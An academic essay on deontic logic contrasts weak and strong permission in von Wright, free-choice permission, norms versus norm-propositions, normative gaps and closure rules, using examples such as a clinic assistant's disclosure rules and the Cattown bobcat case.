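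This argument uses a broader notion of interference than *The Analysis of Norms*, where to prevent an act is to make it impossible. The head of finance does not make it impossible for the head of events to give an order, or for the assistant to obey it. The argument succeeds only if giving an order is an attempt to get somebody to do something, and if a right protects its holder against whatever works against that attempt. Von Wright does think of commands as such attempts, as his picture of the master with the rope shows, but a reader who does not will find the contradiction harder to see.

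Von Wright's wording can also mislead. He says that a sovereign may endorse the conflict if endorsing it means "to permit in the weak sense of tolerate" the two orders. This toleration is weak only compared with a right. It is a strong permission by the definitions he gave five chapters earlier, because an authority has issued it. A reader who took the phrase to mean weak permission would conclude that the director had simply failed to forbid the orders.

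Von Wright decides to count permissions that delegate power as rights, so that sub-authorities can only transmit the sovereign's will and cannot contradict it. He thinks this helps explain why so many philosophers have considered all legal permissions to be rights. He disagrees with them and insists that mere tolerations have a normative status of their own.

A competence might not be a kind of permission. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich point out that under canon law a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers and loses only the permission to use them (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, ed. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). Von Wright can account for part of this, since in his theory an order can exist and bind its subjects even if a superior has forbidden it. But then a sub-authority's power to give binding orders does not come from the superior's permission.

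### Permission as cancelling or barring prohibitions

According to Alchourrón and Bulygin, a permission cancels an existing prohibition or, if there is none, bars a later one. This fits what they call the expressive conception of norms, on which a norm results from using language in a certain way. For example, a speaker can assert that the assistant accepts the invitation, ask whether it does, or command it to. The legal theorist Ota Weinberger explains that permitting and rejecting are also things that speakers do. To permit an act is then to reject a prohibition on it, which a speaker can do before anybody has issued the prohibition, much as a committee can rule out a proposal in advance.

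*Norms of Higher Order* distinguishes two concepts of cancelling a norm. Suppose the manager withdraws the ban on answering journalists. On the first concept, the ban ceases to exist, and answering journalists becomes weakly permitted, as accepting invitations was at the start. On the second, cancelling the ban also creates its negation-norm, here a permission to answer journalists, so answering them becomes strongly permitted. Von Wright thinks it pointless to ask which concept is right, though it may be interesting to find out which one a given legal system uses. Monti wants to replace permissive norms with repeal, which is cancelling in the first sense.

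A permission issued when nothing was forbidden is a good test of the account, because there is no prohibition to cancel under either concept of permission. If "you may accept" has any effect in this case, it must be to bar later prohibitions.

An explicit permission can certainly bar prohibitions by subordinates. If the manager's deputy later tells the assistant to stop accepting invitations, the assistant can reply that the manager has allowed it. Mere toleration would not be enough, because a manager who only tolerates the acceptances has not told the deputy to tolerate them too. In the story of Toro Sentado and his minister, the chief's permission protected the Tuesday hunters only because he had also ruled that the minister may not repeal his norms. In von Wright's terms, the hunters have something like a right against the minister.

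It is less clear that the permission restricts the manager, who can forbid acceptances next week with or without it. If the manager has said nothing about acceptances, adding a prohibition is enough, but a manager who has permitted them must also withdraw the permission, because a corpus of norms cannot contain both. This extra step makes hardly any difference to the assistant unless the permission was also a promise.

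If there is no deputy, no promise and no unstated restriction for the permission to lift, "You may accept" cancels nothing and forbids almost nothing. Yet an assistant who would otherwise have spent the morning trying to reach the manager can now accept before noon, having learned that the manager has thought about invitations and does not mind. On von Wright's first reading of toleration, as a declared intention, providing this information is all the permission does. Ross and Monti could therefore be right that no separate kind of norm is needed to describe this case. The permission still makes a practical difference, because the assistant lacked this information.

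Alchourrón and Bulygin's account thus works best where there are several levels of authority, and explains least about two people in an office. It is also closer to von Wright's than it seems, because on his account too a manager who has permitted an act cannot consistently forbid it. He treats this as a consequence of the permission, whereas Alchourrón and Bulygin treat it as a large part of what permitting is.

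The Polish theorists Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński are more radical. They treat a normative system as the set of logical consequences of a finite number of basic obligations, and exclude both weak and strong permission from it. If the manager's system had a single basic obligation, not to answer journalists, "you may accept" would leave it unchanged. They could describe the deputy's case by adding an obligation on the deputy not to forbid acceptances. For the assistant who has no deputy to worry about, the permission would be a fact about the manager's attitude, which may be the right way to classify it. But a description of the system would then no longer show whether the manager has ever said anything about invitations.

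*Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (*Theoria*, 2024) attributes von Wright's hesitation to two worries, that P might be reducible to O and that P is too thin to express a full permission in a social setting. The article uses Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations to describe a richer, "aggregate" permission, and concludes that P and O can remain interdefinable without threatening the independence of P. This seems correct on the first worry. Each notion can be defined in terms of the other, and von Wright himself defined obligation in terms of permission in 1951, so we cannot tell from the definitions alone which notion is basic. His grades of permission also make the second worry easy to understand, since a manager's toleration is of little use if colleagues may delete the invitations. But defending the interdefinability of P and O does not help to distinguish a manager who has given permission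 from one who has said nothing.

### Free choice and the second sense of "strong"

If a host says "you may take tea or coffee", the guest may take tea, and may also take coffee. Von Wright made the same remark about "you may work or relax", and Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, trace a long-running puzzle to it. The principle at issue is called *free choice permission*:

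P(a or b) → P(a) and P(b)

In standard deontic logic, P(coffee) does not follow from P(tea or coffee). P(tea or coffee) is true if a guest takes tea or coffee in at least one acceptable world. If the guest takes only tea in every acceptable world, P(tea or coffee) is true but P(coffee) is false.

Many logicians call a permission that obeys the principle a "strong permission", but von Wright meant something else by the term in 1963. Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015) distinguish the two uses in a footnote to *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*. They study the *open reading* of permission, on which an act is permitted if every way of doing it is acceptable under the rules. In their example, an airline allows Ann to board through the front or the back door, and either way is legal. On the rival reading, an act is permitted if at least one way of doing it is acceptable.

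In *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, Shi (2024) describes a large factory that is to discharge a pollutant into a river. A smaller factory upstream may discharge up to 60 grams a day, and more than 100 grams in total kills the fish. If the city permits the large factory to discharge any amount that ensures the fish survive, the factory may discharge any amount up to 40 grams, and the permission is strong in the free-choice sense. If a contract instead obliges the factory to discharge at least 30 grams, Shi calls its permission to ensure the fish survive weak, because the contract permits some amounts that would ensure this, such as 35 grams, but not others, such as 20 grams.

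Neither sense of "strong" implies the other. A manager who says "you may answer by letter or by telephone, and I'll tell you which" has issued a permission, so answering by one or the other is strongly permitted in von Wright's sense, but the assistant does not yet have a choice. Conversely, if the manager has issued no norms at all, every way of accepting an invitation is free of violations. If that is enough to make it acceptable, accepting is strongly permitted on the open reading, although nobody has permitted it. Together with the passage about sub-authorities, this makes three contrasts that go by the same pair of words:

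| Source | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|
| *The Analysis of Norms* | no norm forbids the act | the authority has permitted the act, expressly or by implication |
| *Norms of Higher Order* | the authority tolerates the act | the authority also forbids others to interfere |
| Shi | some permitted action achieves the result | every action that achieves the result is permitted |

Von Wright's own later usage adds to the confusion over terms. In a 1968 passage that Anglberger and colleagues quote, he discusses "weak permission calculi" in which a permission to do one thing is also a permission to do it together with anything else. Permission behaves this way on the open reading, which most later authors would call strong.

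### Why free choice makes everything permitted

Adding free choice to standard deontic logic as an axiom, the obvious remedy, has unacceptable consequences, as a short derivation shows. Let a be accepting an invitation and b any other act, such as answering a journalist.

1. Suppose that P(a).
2. By propositional logic, a implies "a or b".
3. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something permitted is itself permitted, so P(a or b).
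4. By free choice, P(a) and P(b), and therefore P(b).

Thus, if one act is permitted, every act is. Since P(b) is equivalent to not-O(not-b), nothing is then forbidden or obligatory. In an example Governatori and Rotolo take from the literature, if you may order soup, then it is not true that you ought to pay the bill.

Step 3, often called *weakening*, is valid on the usual reading of P. If the assistant accepts in some acceptable world, then it accepts or answers a journalist in that world. Step 4 requires an acceptable world for each alternative, which the first three steps don't provide. Governatori and Rotolo stress that this problem doesn't depend on defining P as not-O(not-). The same four steps work for an independent permission operator, as long as weakening holds for it. Separating von Wright's strong permission from weak permission is therefore not enough to make free choice safe.

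Some accounts keep the logic unchanged and explain free choice by what listeners infer about speakers' intentions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) mentions both formal and pragmatic accounts and reports no clear consensus on a single treatment. Logicians who want the inference to be valid have to give up or restrict something in the derivation.

Anglberger and colleagues give up weakening. This is natural on the open reading, because even if every way of accepting an invitation is acceptable, it does not follow that every way of accepting an invitation or answering a journalist is acceptable. But accepting an invitation is logically equivalent to either accepting it and insulting the organizer or accepting it and not insulting the organizer. If logically equivalent acts have the same status, free choice still yields a permission to accept and insult the organizer.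 Anglberger and colleagues reply that the manager should have described the permitted act more precisely, as accepting without insulting anyone. Taken strictly, this would require the manager to list every objectionable way of accepting an invitation, which is no easier than making an inventory of acts. They also suggest, more practically, that a permission can hold by default and lapse in exceptional cases. For example, permission to donate part of a salary does not cover donating it and stealing the same amount back from a neighbour.

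Under the open reading, the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted also becomes much harder to satisfy. If saving a drowning child is obligatory and therefore permitted, every way of saving the child must be acceptable, even one that sacrifices another child. Anglberger and colleagues accept the principle, but only by treating an obligatory act as one that includes all the acceptable ways of acting and no others. Ordinary orders, such as "write to the organizers", are rarely that precise.

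In the same conference volume as the paper on priests, Wang and Wang change what the letters stand for. They distinguish types of action from the individual actions, or tokens, of each type. A type is permitted if, for each of its tokens, the agent performs that token in at least one ideal world. For example, if you may take one day off next week, you may take any of the days. If you may take only Monday, the general permission is false. Weakening and replacing logically equivalent descriptions are both invalid in this system, so the four-step derivation fails.

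Their system also rejects a harmless-looking step, from a permission to do a to a permission to do "a and a". Doing a twice may involve two different tokens, each permitted only without the other. Wang and Wang show that this step, combined with free choice and a plausible distribution law, would turn a permission to do a or b into a permission to do both, so the guest who may take tea or coffee could take both. Some critics think that quantifying over every token is too strong, since there are always bizarre ways of doing a thing. Wang and Wang answer that the quantifier ranges only over acts relevant in the context. This seems reasonable, but it leaves whoever builds the model to choose which acts are relevant.

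Another option is to keep free choice but attach a condition to it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) does this because unrestricted free choice leads to an explosion of permissions, even when it is applied only to disjunctions that do not come from weakening. Governatori and Rotolo, who use separate operators for weak and strong permission in von Wright's sense, state the condition in terms of weak permission. Suppose "a or b" is strongly permitted. If a is forbidden, b is strongly permitted. If neither is forbidden, both are strongly permitted.

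Their example is a dinner at which etiquette allows guests to eat or talk but forbids talking while eating. Unrestricted free choice would permit a guest who is eating to talk, despite the prohibition. With the condition, the prohibition removes that option and leaves only the permission to eat.

The condition prevents a forbidden act from becoming permitted, but it does not always preserve the distinction between weak and strong permission. Suppose the manager strongly permits the assistant "to accept or not to accept". This is a tautology, and adding "or to telephone the organizer" gives a logically equivalent one. If nobody has forbidden the telephone call, the rule of Governatori and Rotolo makes it strongly permitted. The rule also makes every other act that nobody has forbidden strongly permitted, as if the manager had expressly permitted them all. Governatori and Rotolo suggest either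 ruling out strong permissions of tautologies or treating logically equivalent acts differently, which they find more problematic. The first remedy causes little difficulty if one writes "you may accept or not, as you like" as two permissions, P(a) and P(not-a), and not as a single permission to do one or the other.

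## Norms, statements about norms, and gaps

"You are not forbidden to accept invitations" can be used to give permission or merely to convey information. If the manager says it in answer to the assistant's question, the assistant will probably take it to mean "go ahead". If a colleague who has read all the manager's instructions says it, the colleague is only reporting that the instructions contain no such prohibition. The manager might also mean only that ("I've never forbidden it, but let me think"). The report is true as long as accepting is weakly permitted, but accepting is strongly permitted only if the manager gives the go-ahead.

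### Giving a permission and reporting one

Von Wright's example of this ambiguity, in the chapter *Norms Language and Truth* of *Norm and Action*, is "You may park your car in front of my house". A householder who says this to a visitor may be giving permission, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false. The householder may instead be telling the visitor about the parking regulations, in which case the sentence is true if a regulation permits parking there. Von Wright calls the proposition that a certain norm exists a norm-proposition. A speaker can also give a norm and report it at the same time, for instance by reminding someone of an order in a tone that gives the order again. Von Wright credits the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with first clearly noticing the ambiguity. Hedenius's 1941 book distinguished "genuine" legal sentences, which lay down the law, from "spurious"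 ones, which report it.

The question "why?" has different answers for the report and the norm. The answer to "Why may I park here?" is that a regulation permits it, which von Wright calls the truth-ground of the report. The answer to "Why is there such a regulation?" concerns the aims of whoever made it. Von Wright says that, in general, the truth-ground of a statement that something may be done is the existence of a norm. This does not fit weak permission. If no regulation deals with the street, a passer-by who says "you may park here" has no norm to cite. The statement can be true only if it means that no norm prohibits parking there.

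In his chapter on deontic logic, von Wright gives the symbols O and P both a prescriptive and a descriptive reading. P(a) is a permission on the prescriptive reading and a report that the permission exists on the descriptive one. He allows the connectives "not", "and" and "or" to combine such formulas only on the descriptive reading, because these connectives form true or false compounds from true or false parts. So not-O(not-a) can only report that there is no prohibition on a, and an authority has to use P(a) to issue the permission.

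Von Wright said he did not know whether to call the result a theory of norms or of statements about norms. Žarnić reports in *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities* that Bulygin later called this von Wright's "eclectic" phase. It followed a "dogmatic" phase in the 1950s, when von Wright ignored the fact that norms are neither true nor false.

On the descriptive reading, the two halves of the old definition of permission become claims about what some authority has done. "What is permitted is not forbidden" is false if the authority has both permitted and forbidden the same act, and "what is not forbidden is permitted" is false if it has said nothing about the act.

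### Separate symbols for norms and reports

Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that norms and norm-propositions might obey different logical laws, and therefore gave them different symbols. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, reconstructs their system. They keep O and P for norms and add the expression "it follows from what x has promulgated that", where x is an authority. With it they define two kinds of report:

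- x strongly permits a if it follows from what x has promulgated that P(a).
- x weakly permits a if it does not follow from what x has promulgated that O(not-a).

The word "not" can now go in two places. "The manager has ruled that accepting is not permitted" reports a prohibition. "The manager has not ruled that accepting is permitted" is also true of a manager who has never mentioned the subject. The everyday sentence "the manager doesn't permit it" could mean either, so it can lead people to mistake silence for a prohibition.

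Alchourrón and Bulygin keep the old definition for the norms themselves, so P(a) is equivalent to not-O(not-a). Weak and strong permission still differ, because an authority must say something about a to rule that there is no obligation to omit a, but can fail to rule that there is such an obligation by saying nothing.

This leaves much less at stake in the dispute with Ross. Even if he is right that a permission is just the absence of an obligation, an authority that has declared the obligation absent differs from one that has made no declaration, and it may well matter to the assistant which kind of manager it works for. One can therefore accept Ross's reduction of permission to obligation and still distinguish weak from strong permission.

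The drawback is that a norm must then be something that can be negated. In Åqvist's models, O(a) is true at a possible world if a holds in all the worlds that are ideal relative to that world, and false otherwise. Von Wright had held that only reports about norms could be true or false.

*Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* openly accepts this. On its account, the content of a norm is a proposition, for example that the assistant may accept invitations. The manager can make this proposition true by uttering it normatively in the right circumstances. When a colleague asserts the same proposition, its truth depends on the manager's system of norms. The two utterances differ in kind, but the same logic applies to both. The article offers this as a solution to Jørgensen's problem, which is how norms can follow from one another if they are neither true nor false. A single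 logic would be simpler than two, but it would still be necessary to distinguish what the manager's norms settle from what they leave open, because weak and strong permission differ only over what is left open.

### Definitions relative to a set of norms

Let N be the set of norms that an authority has issued, and let Cn(N) be N together with everything that follows from it. The usual definitions use this notation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach as the most popular in legal logic.

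- An act a is *weakly permitted* if O(not-a) is not in Cn(N).
- An act a is *strongly permitted* if P(a) is in Cn(N).

Unlike von Wright's official definition of 1963, this one lets an act be both strongly permitted and forbidden, if the norms contradict each other.

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that answers enquiries about patients. The clinic has told it that it may disclose appointment times but must not disclose diagnoses. An insurer asks for a summary of a patient's charges, and nobody has given the assistant a norm about that.

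| Act a | P(a) in Cn(N)? | O(not-a) in Cn(N)? | Strongly permitted? | Weakly permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disclosing an appointment time | yes | no | yes | yes |
| disclosing a diagnosis | no | yes | no | no |
| sending the insurer a summary of charges | no | no | no | yes |

The last row is a gap, because Cn(N) contains neither a permission to send the summary nor a prohibition on sending it. A command to send it would also close the gap, since O(a) entails P(a). A permission not to send it would leave the gap open, just as "you need not accept" gave no status to accepting.

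The contents of the summary matter because Cn(N) includes consequences that nobody has spelled out. If the summary named the patient's illness, sending it would disclose a diagnosis. The clinic's existing norms would then imply a prohibition on sending it, and there would be no gap. An assistant that searched its instructions for the word "insurer" and found nothing would wrongly conclude that sending the summary was weakly permitted.

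A strong permission is also easier to establish than a weak one. To show that disclosing appointment times is strongly permitted, the assistant needs to find only one norm that permits it, or a few that jointly entail the permission. To show that sending the summary is weakly permitted, it needs to know all the clinic's norms and what follows from them. If the clinic adds norms without repealing any, Cn(N) can grow but not shrink, so the assistant can gain strong permissions and lose weak ones, but not the reverse. Someone who has read only half the clinic's rules can therefore be sure of some strong permissions but not, in general, of any weak ones.

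Weak and strong permission also differ in how they apply to alternatives. Åqvist lists a law of Alchourrón's on which "a or b" is weakly permitted if and only if a is weakly permitted or b is. For strong permission, only one direction holds: "a or b" is strongly permitted if either a or b is, but it can also be strongly permitted when neither is. The manager who allowed an answer by letter or by telephone, but had yet to say which, had not strongly permitted either in particular.

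### When weak and strong permission coincide

Call N consistent if Cn(N) never contains both P(a) and O(not-a) for the same act. This also rules out conflicting commands, because O(a) entails P(a). In a consistent set of norms, strong permission implies weak permission:

1. Suppose that a is strongly permitted, so P(a) is in Cn(N).
2. If O(not-a) were in Cn(N) as well, N would be inconsistent.
3. So O(not-a) is not in Cn(N), and a is weakly permitted.

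Governatori and Rotolo add an axiom to their logic to secure this result. It does not follow from the meaning of strong permission alone.

In a set of norms without gaps, weak permission implies strong permission:

1. Suppose that a is weakly permitted, so O(not-a) is not in Cn(N).
2. Since N has no gaps, Cn(N) contains either P(a) or O(not-a).
3. So P(a) is in Cn(N), and a is strongly permitted.

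If N is consistent and has no gaps, the weakly permitted acts are exactly the strongly permitted ones. Otherwise the two notions differ, because an act on which the norms conflict is strongly but not weakly permitted, and an act in a gap is weakly but not strongly permitted.

The clinic's norms are consistent, so the one act they strongly permit is also weakly permitted. They also have a gap, so the summary is weakly permitted without being strongly permitted. An act can be strongly permitted without being weakly permitted only if norms conflict. Suppose the regional health authority, which also has power over the assistant, forbids it to disclose appointment times and issues no other norms.

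| Act | Clinic's norms | Health authority's norms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclosing an appointment time | strongly and weakly permitted | forbidden | strongly permitted and forbidden |
| disclosing a diagnosis | forbidden | only weakly permitted | forbidden |
| sending a summary of charges | only weakly permitted | only weakly permitted | only weakly permitted |

Neither authority has contradicted itself. For von Wright this is a conflict between two wills, and the two sets of norms do not form one corpus. But the assistant has to act under both. It can avoid breaking any norm by not disclosing appointment times, but it cannot use the clinic's permission without disobeying the health authority. If the clinic had ordered disclosure instead of permitting it, the assistant would have had to disobey one of them.

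Alchourrón used norm-propositions to answer an objection to the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Critics said that lawyers often find the same act both obligatory and prohibited, so an obligatory act need not be permitted. He agreed that such cases are common, but thought that they concern what authorities have promulgated. If an authority has made an act obligatory, it has also strongly permitted it, even if it has prohibited the act too. The cases are instead counterexamples to the principle that no act is both obligatory and prohibited. The two principles are equivalent in standard deontic logic, so the critics could not reject one and keep the other. Their objection does succeed if "permitted" means weakly permitted, since a prohibited act is never weakly permitted, even if it is also obligatory.

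Whether every act is either permitted or prohibited also depends on which sense of permission is meant. Every act is either weakly permitted or prohibited, and never both. An act can be both strongly permitted and prohibited, as with the appointment time, or neither, as with the summary.

In Åqvist's system, P(a) is equivalent to not-O(not-a), so the clinic's permission and the health authority's prohibition contradict each other if we treat them as the norms of one authority. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so disclosing diagnoses would become strongly permitted, sending the summary would become both permitted and forbidden, and the gap would vanish. The system does allow an authority to have conflicting norms, as Alchourrón wanted, but every act then becomes both strongly permitted and forbidden.

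The table avoids this by deriving the consequences of each authority's norms separately before combining them. That does not help when a single authority contradicts itself. For people subject to an inconsistent system, Žarnić recommends a logic in which contradictions do not entail everything, and thinks one developed by the philosopher Graham Priest may be suitable.

### What standard deontic logic assumes

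Standard deontic logic makes P(a) equivalent to not-O(not-a) for every act. If we use it to describe an actual set of norms, an act is strongly permitted exactly when it is weakly permitted, so the set has no conflicts and no gaps. Von Wright came to the same view late in his career, writing in a 1999 passage that Žarnić quotes that the classic system, read descriptively, pictures "a gapless and contradiction-free system of norms". An actual system may have these "perfection"-properties, and people may want it to, but he doubted that logic could guarantee them. He had come to think of deontic logic as a study of the conditions that rational norm-giving must satisfy.

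Žarnić turns this idea into a theorem. Alchourrón and Bulygin had described a system by a single set of commanded propositions, and counted an act as permitted if its omission was not among the set's consequences. That captures only weak permission, so Žarnić uses two sets. The *norm-set* contains whatever the authority has made obligatory, and the *counter-set* contains the negation of whatever it has permitted. The clinic forbids disclosing a diagnosis by putting "the assistant does not disclose the diagnosis" into the norm-set, and permits disclosing an appointment time by putting "the assistant does not disclose the time" into the counter-set. The counter-set entry means, in effect, that the clinic does not require the assistant to withhold the time.

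A conflict is a sentence in both sets. For example, adding the health authority's prohibition to the clinic's norms puts "the assistant does not disclose the time" in both. A gap is a sentence in neither set, such as "the assistant does not send the summary". The counter-set can harmlessly contain both a sentence and its negation, because this only means the act is optional, whereas the same pair in the norm-set would be a conflict of obligations.

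Žarnić calls a system ideal if its two sets do not overlap and together leave nothing out, and if the norm-set is consistent and contains everything that follows from its members. Every theorem of standard deontic logic, translated into claims about the two sets, is true of every ideal system.

"Ideal" is a purely formal term here. Žarnić points out that a system which permits everything and prohibits nothing also counts as ideal, so a clinic could have ideal norms by letting the assistant disclose anything. Consistency and the absence of gaps also seem to be different demands. If a clinic permits and forbids the same disclosure, it has made a mistake, and its staff cannot rely on what it told them. But a clinic may never have considered summaries of charges because it has not needed to, and it is hard to see why this makes its norm-giving less rational until somebody asks for one.

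### Indifference and incomparability

Calegari and colleagues distinguish explicit permission from silence without using Cn(N). They interpret norms as preferences that hold if everything else is equal, a kind of preference von Wright described. An obligation corresponds to a preference for situations in which people comply with it over otherwise identical situations in which they do not. If a norm permits people both to do something and to leave it undone, the two situations are equally good. If no norm deals with the matter, the two situations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

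Their example is Cattown, a town of cat lovers whose mayor, Mary, makes rules to suit most residents. She forbids dogs and allows people to have a cat or not. Anyone who has a dog anyway must put up a fence, any fence must be white, and houses without a dog should have no fence. The rules do not mention bobcats. John wants to keep one in his garden and believes he may, but Mary thinks he should have asked.

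Calegari and colleagues represent these rules as a *CP-net*, a compact way of writing down conditional preferences that is also used elsewhere in AI. It has a variable for each feature of a house (cat, dog, fence, white fence, bobcat) and a table of preferences for each variable. The five variables give 32 possible situations. Two situations that differ only in whether there is a cat are equally good. The table for bobcats is empty, so the ranking splits into two unconnected parts, one with bobcats and one without.

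Von Wright's 1951 system cannot express this distinction, because it would classify both keeping a cat and keeping a bobcat as "indifferent".

Two situations can be incomparable even when the authority has regulated the acts involved. Suppose a clinic forbids its assistant to disclose diagnoses and also forbids it to delete messages, without saying which is worse. A situation in which the assistant breaks only the first rule is then incomparable with one in which it breaks only the second. Calegari and colleagues call this *weak incomparability*, because a chain of better and worse situations still connects the two indirectly. For instance, both are worse than the situation in which the assistant breaks neither rule. In *strong incomparability* nothing connects the two situations, even indirectly, and they use it to represent silence about bobcats. They regard the weak kind as easier to repair,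 because the authority has already expressed all the relevant preferences and need only say how they bear on each other, whereas repairing the strong kind may require information that nobody has.

Treating silence as incomparability has an odd consequence. A resident who replaces a dog with a cat improves matters, since having no dog is better and having a cat makes no difference. A resident who replaces a dog with a bobcat makes matters neither better nor worse, because every situation with a bobcat is incomparable with every situation without one. But by the definitions in terms of Cn(N), this resident was breaking a norm before and is breaking none now, and it seems natural to call that an improvement, at least as far as the town's rules are concerned. So incomparability is not quite the same as weak permission, which guarantees that the resident with the bobcat is violating no norm.

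The preference account also covers fewer cases. It cannot separately represent a permission to do something that leaves open whether one may also omit it. Calegari and colleagues assume that every such permission comes either from an obligation or from a permission both to do the act and to omit it. The clinic's "you may disclose the time" would therefore count as indifference only if the assistant may also refuse to disclose it, which the clinic has not said. A single ranking also cannot represent the conflict with the health authority, because disclosing the time cannot be both as good as not disclosing it and worse. Each authority would need its own ranking.

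Calegari and colleagues ask whether Mary and John merely misunderstand each other's notion of permission. To some extent they do. Keeping a bobcat is weakly permitted, so John is right that he would break no rule, and it is not strongly permitted, so Mary is right that nobody has allowed it. But Mary also thinks that John should have asked, and none of her rules requires residents to ask about animals that the rules do not mention. She would need a further rule for that, and John would need one to claim that the town has given him permission.

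## Default rules that close a system of norms

John could claim the town's permission for his bobcat if Mary issued a permissive closure rule, a norm that residents may do whatever the town's other norms do not forbid. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, cites Article 19 of Argentina's constitution as an actual example. Mary could instead issue a prohibitive closure rule, which would forbid whatever the other norms do not permit, including John's bobcat.

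Permissive closure is easy to confuse with weak permission because both depend on the absence of a prohibition. If N is the set of the town's other norms, the rule has this form for every act a:

if O(not-a) is not in Cn(N), then P(a)

The rule's condition is the definition of weak permission, and its consequence is a permission that residents have only because Mary issued the rule. Once she issues it, every weakly permitted act in the town is also strongly permitted, so the two terms apply to the same acts.

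Weak and strong permission still do not mean the same thing. If Mary later repeals the rule and puts nothing in its place, keeping a bobcat is no longer strongly permitted, but it is still weakly permitted because it is still not prohibited.

### Two readings of "no crime without a law"

The best-known principle of this kind is *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". In *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright finds two sensible readings of it and argues that neither supports the view that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, although the principle seems to support it.

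On one reading, the principle limits the authority's right to punish. Lawyers often phrase this version as *nulla poena sine lege*, "no punishment without a law". It would have barred the legislature in Ryding's example from carrying out its plan to punish people for acts they did before it had decided whether to criminalize them. But a limit on punishment does not establish what citizens may do.

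This reading is closer to permission than von Wright implies. He had suggested that an authority which tolerates an act may be promising not to interfere with it, and a promise not to punish is similar, but an authority can interfere without punishing. Ryding mentions that Poland's military government interned members of the trade union Solidarity after 13 December 1981 and called this a precaution, not a punishment. A government could do that and still respect the rule about punishment, but it could not claim to be tolerating what the members did.

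On the other reading, called permissive closure, the principle is a permissive norm with an unusual content, namely all the acts and forbearances that the system does not already forbid. Von Wright calls a system that contains such a norm *closed*, because its norms cover every act, and a system with gaps *open*. Whether a given system is closed depends on what its authority has issued. Lawmakers can do without the principle in its punitive form, as Nazi criminal law did after the Weimar constitution had guaranteed it.

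### Kelsen's claim that the law has no gaps

In a note to the same passage, von Wright says that Kelsen was wrong to argue that a legal order cannot have gaps. He thinks Kelsen's argument depends on assuming that the law leaves citizens free to do whatever it does not prohibit. If that were a truth of logic, every legal system would be closed and nobody would need to enact a closure rule.

Kelsen's position is more reasonable than it may seem. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen (1949) says that a legal rule forbids theft by requiring judges to punish every thief. Whether the law forbids an act then depends on whether it attaches a sanction to the act, and the answer is always yes or no. A court whose only task is to apply sanctions can therefore decide every case by ordering the sanction if the law prescribes one and dismissing the charge if it doesn't.

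Von Wright could accept all of this, because he agrees that an unregulated act is not forbidden. He denies only that the law has permitted it. Kelsen can hardly disagree, because on his own account the law permits something only by imposing a duty on someone else, so where it imposes no duties it gives no permission. The unregulated act is therefore only weakly permitted. Every case seems to be decidable under the criminal law, as Kelsen holds, even though that law can leave acts unregulated, as von Wright holds.

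A later version of Kelsen's idea relies on the rules for judges. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón hold that a legal system is complete in a derivative sense, because its norms of adjudication are always complete even if its norms for citizens are not. But a complete set of instructions for judges need not require them to treat unmentioned acts as permitted. *(Organische) Rechtslücken*, which rejects Kelsen's view that talk of gaps is mere ideology, describes a provision its author wrote for the Slovene Courts Act. The provision requires a judge in an unregulated case to decide as if there were an indefinite number of equal cases, and this could lead to a decision for either side.

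### The dilemma of Alchourrón and Bulygin

Alchourrón and Bulygin made the standard case against closure by logic in *Normative Systems* (1971). They treat the sentence "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" as a description of a system and ask what "permitted" means in it. Spector restates their case in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos* (2013).

- If it means weakly permitted, the sentence becomes: if no prohibition on a follows from the system, then no prohibition on a follows from the system. This is true of every system, even one without any norms.
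- If it means strongly permitted, the sentence becomes: if no prohibition on a follows from the system, then a permission to do a follows from it. This is true of some systems and false of others.

The clinic's norms are a counterexample to the strong version because they imply neither a permission to send the insurer a summary of charges nor a prohibition on sending it. So the sentence is either trivial, in which case it cannot fill a gap, or a claim that somebody has to check against the norms.

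Unlike these descriptions, a closure rule is a norm, so it is neither true nor false, but issuing it makes the strong version true. Alchourrón and Bulygin later complained that von Wright had distinguished two concepts of permission where there are three: the permission an authority gives, the report that the authority has given it, and the report that the authority has not forbidden the act. A closure rule gives the first kind of permission for every act the authority has not forbidden.

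They also describe a trick that they think legal philosophers often use, which is to define a gap as an act that is neither forbidden nor weakly permitted and then conclude that there are no gaps. Von Wright's 1951 principle that any given act or its negation is permitted does not rule out gaps either, because it need not be true of what an authority has actually issued. The clinic, for example, has strongly permitted neither sending the summary nor not sending it. And if an authority contradicts itself by forbidding both an act and its omission, neither is even weakly permitted.

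### Raz's defence of closure

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in a 1979 paper that closure rules are "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules". He accepted that the law leaves some questions unsettled because its terms are vague or its reasons conflict, but denied that it can leave questions unsettled because no rule addresses them.

Dworkin objected to the legal positivist view that every truth about the law rests on a social source, such as a statute or a precedent. If no source makes an act obligatory, then it is true that the act is not obligatory. On this view that truth would also need a source, so the absence of a source would guarantee that there was one. Raz replied that only statements that the law requires something need a source, and that statements that it does not require something are true because there is no such source.

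His argument against gaps uses the notion of a *conclusive* reason, one that no other reason outweighs or cancels. A person has a *conclusive permission* to omit an act if there is no conclusive reason to do it. In outline, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose there is a gap about a. Then the law gives no conclusive reason to do a, and there is also no conclusive legal permission to omit a.
2. By the definition of conclusive permission, it is then false that legally there is no conclusive reason to do a.
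3. "Legally there is no reason" means the same as "the law gives no reason".
4. So the law gives no conclusive reason to do a, and it is false that it gives none, which is a contradiction.

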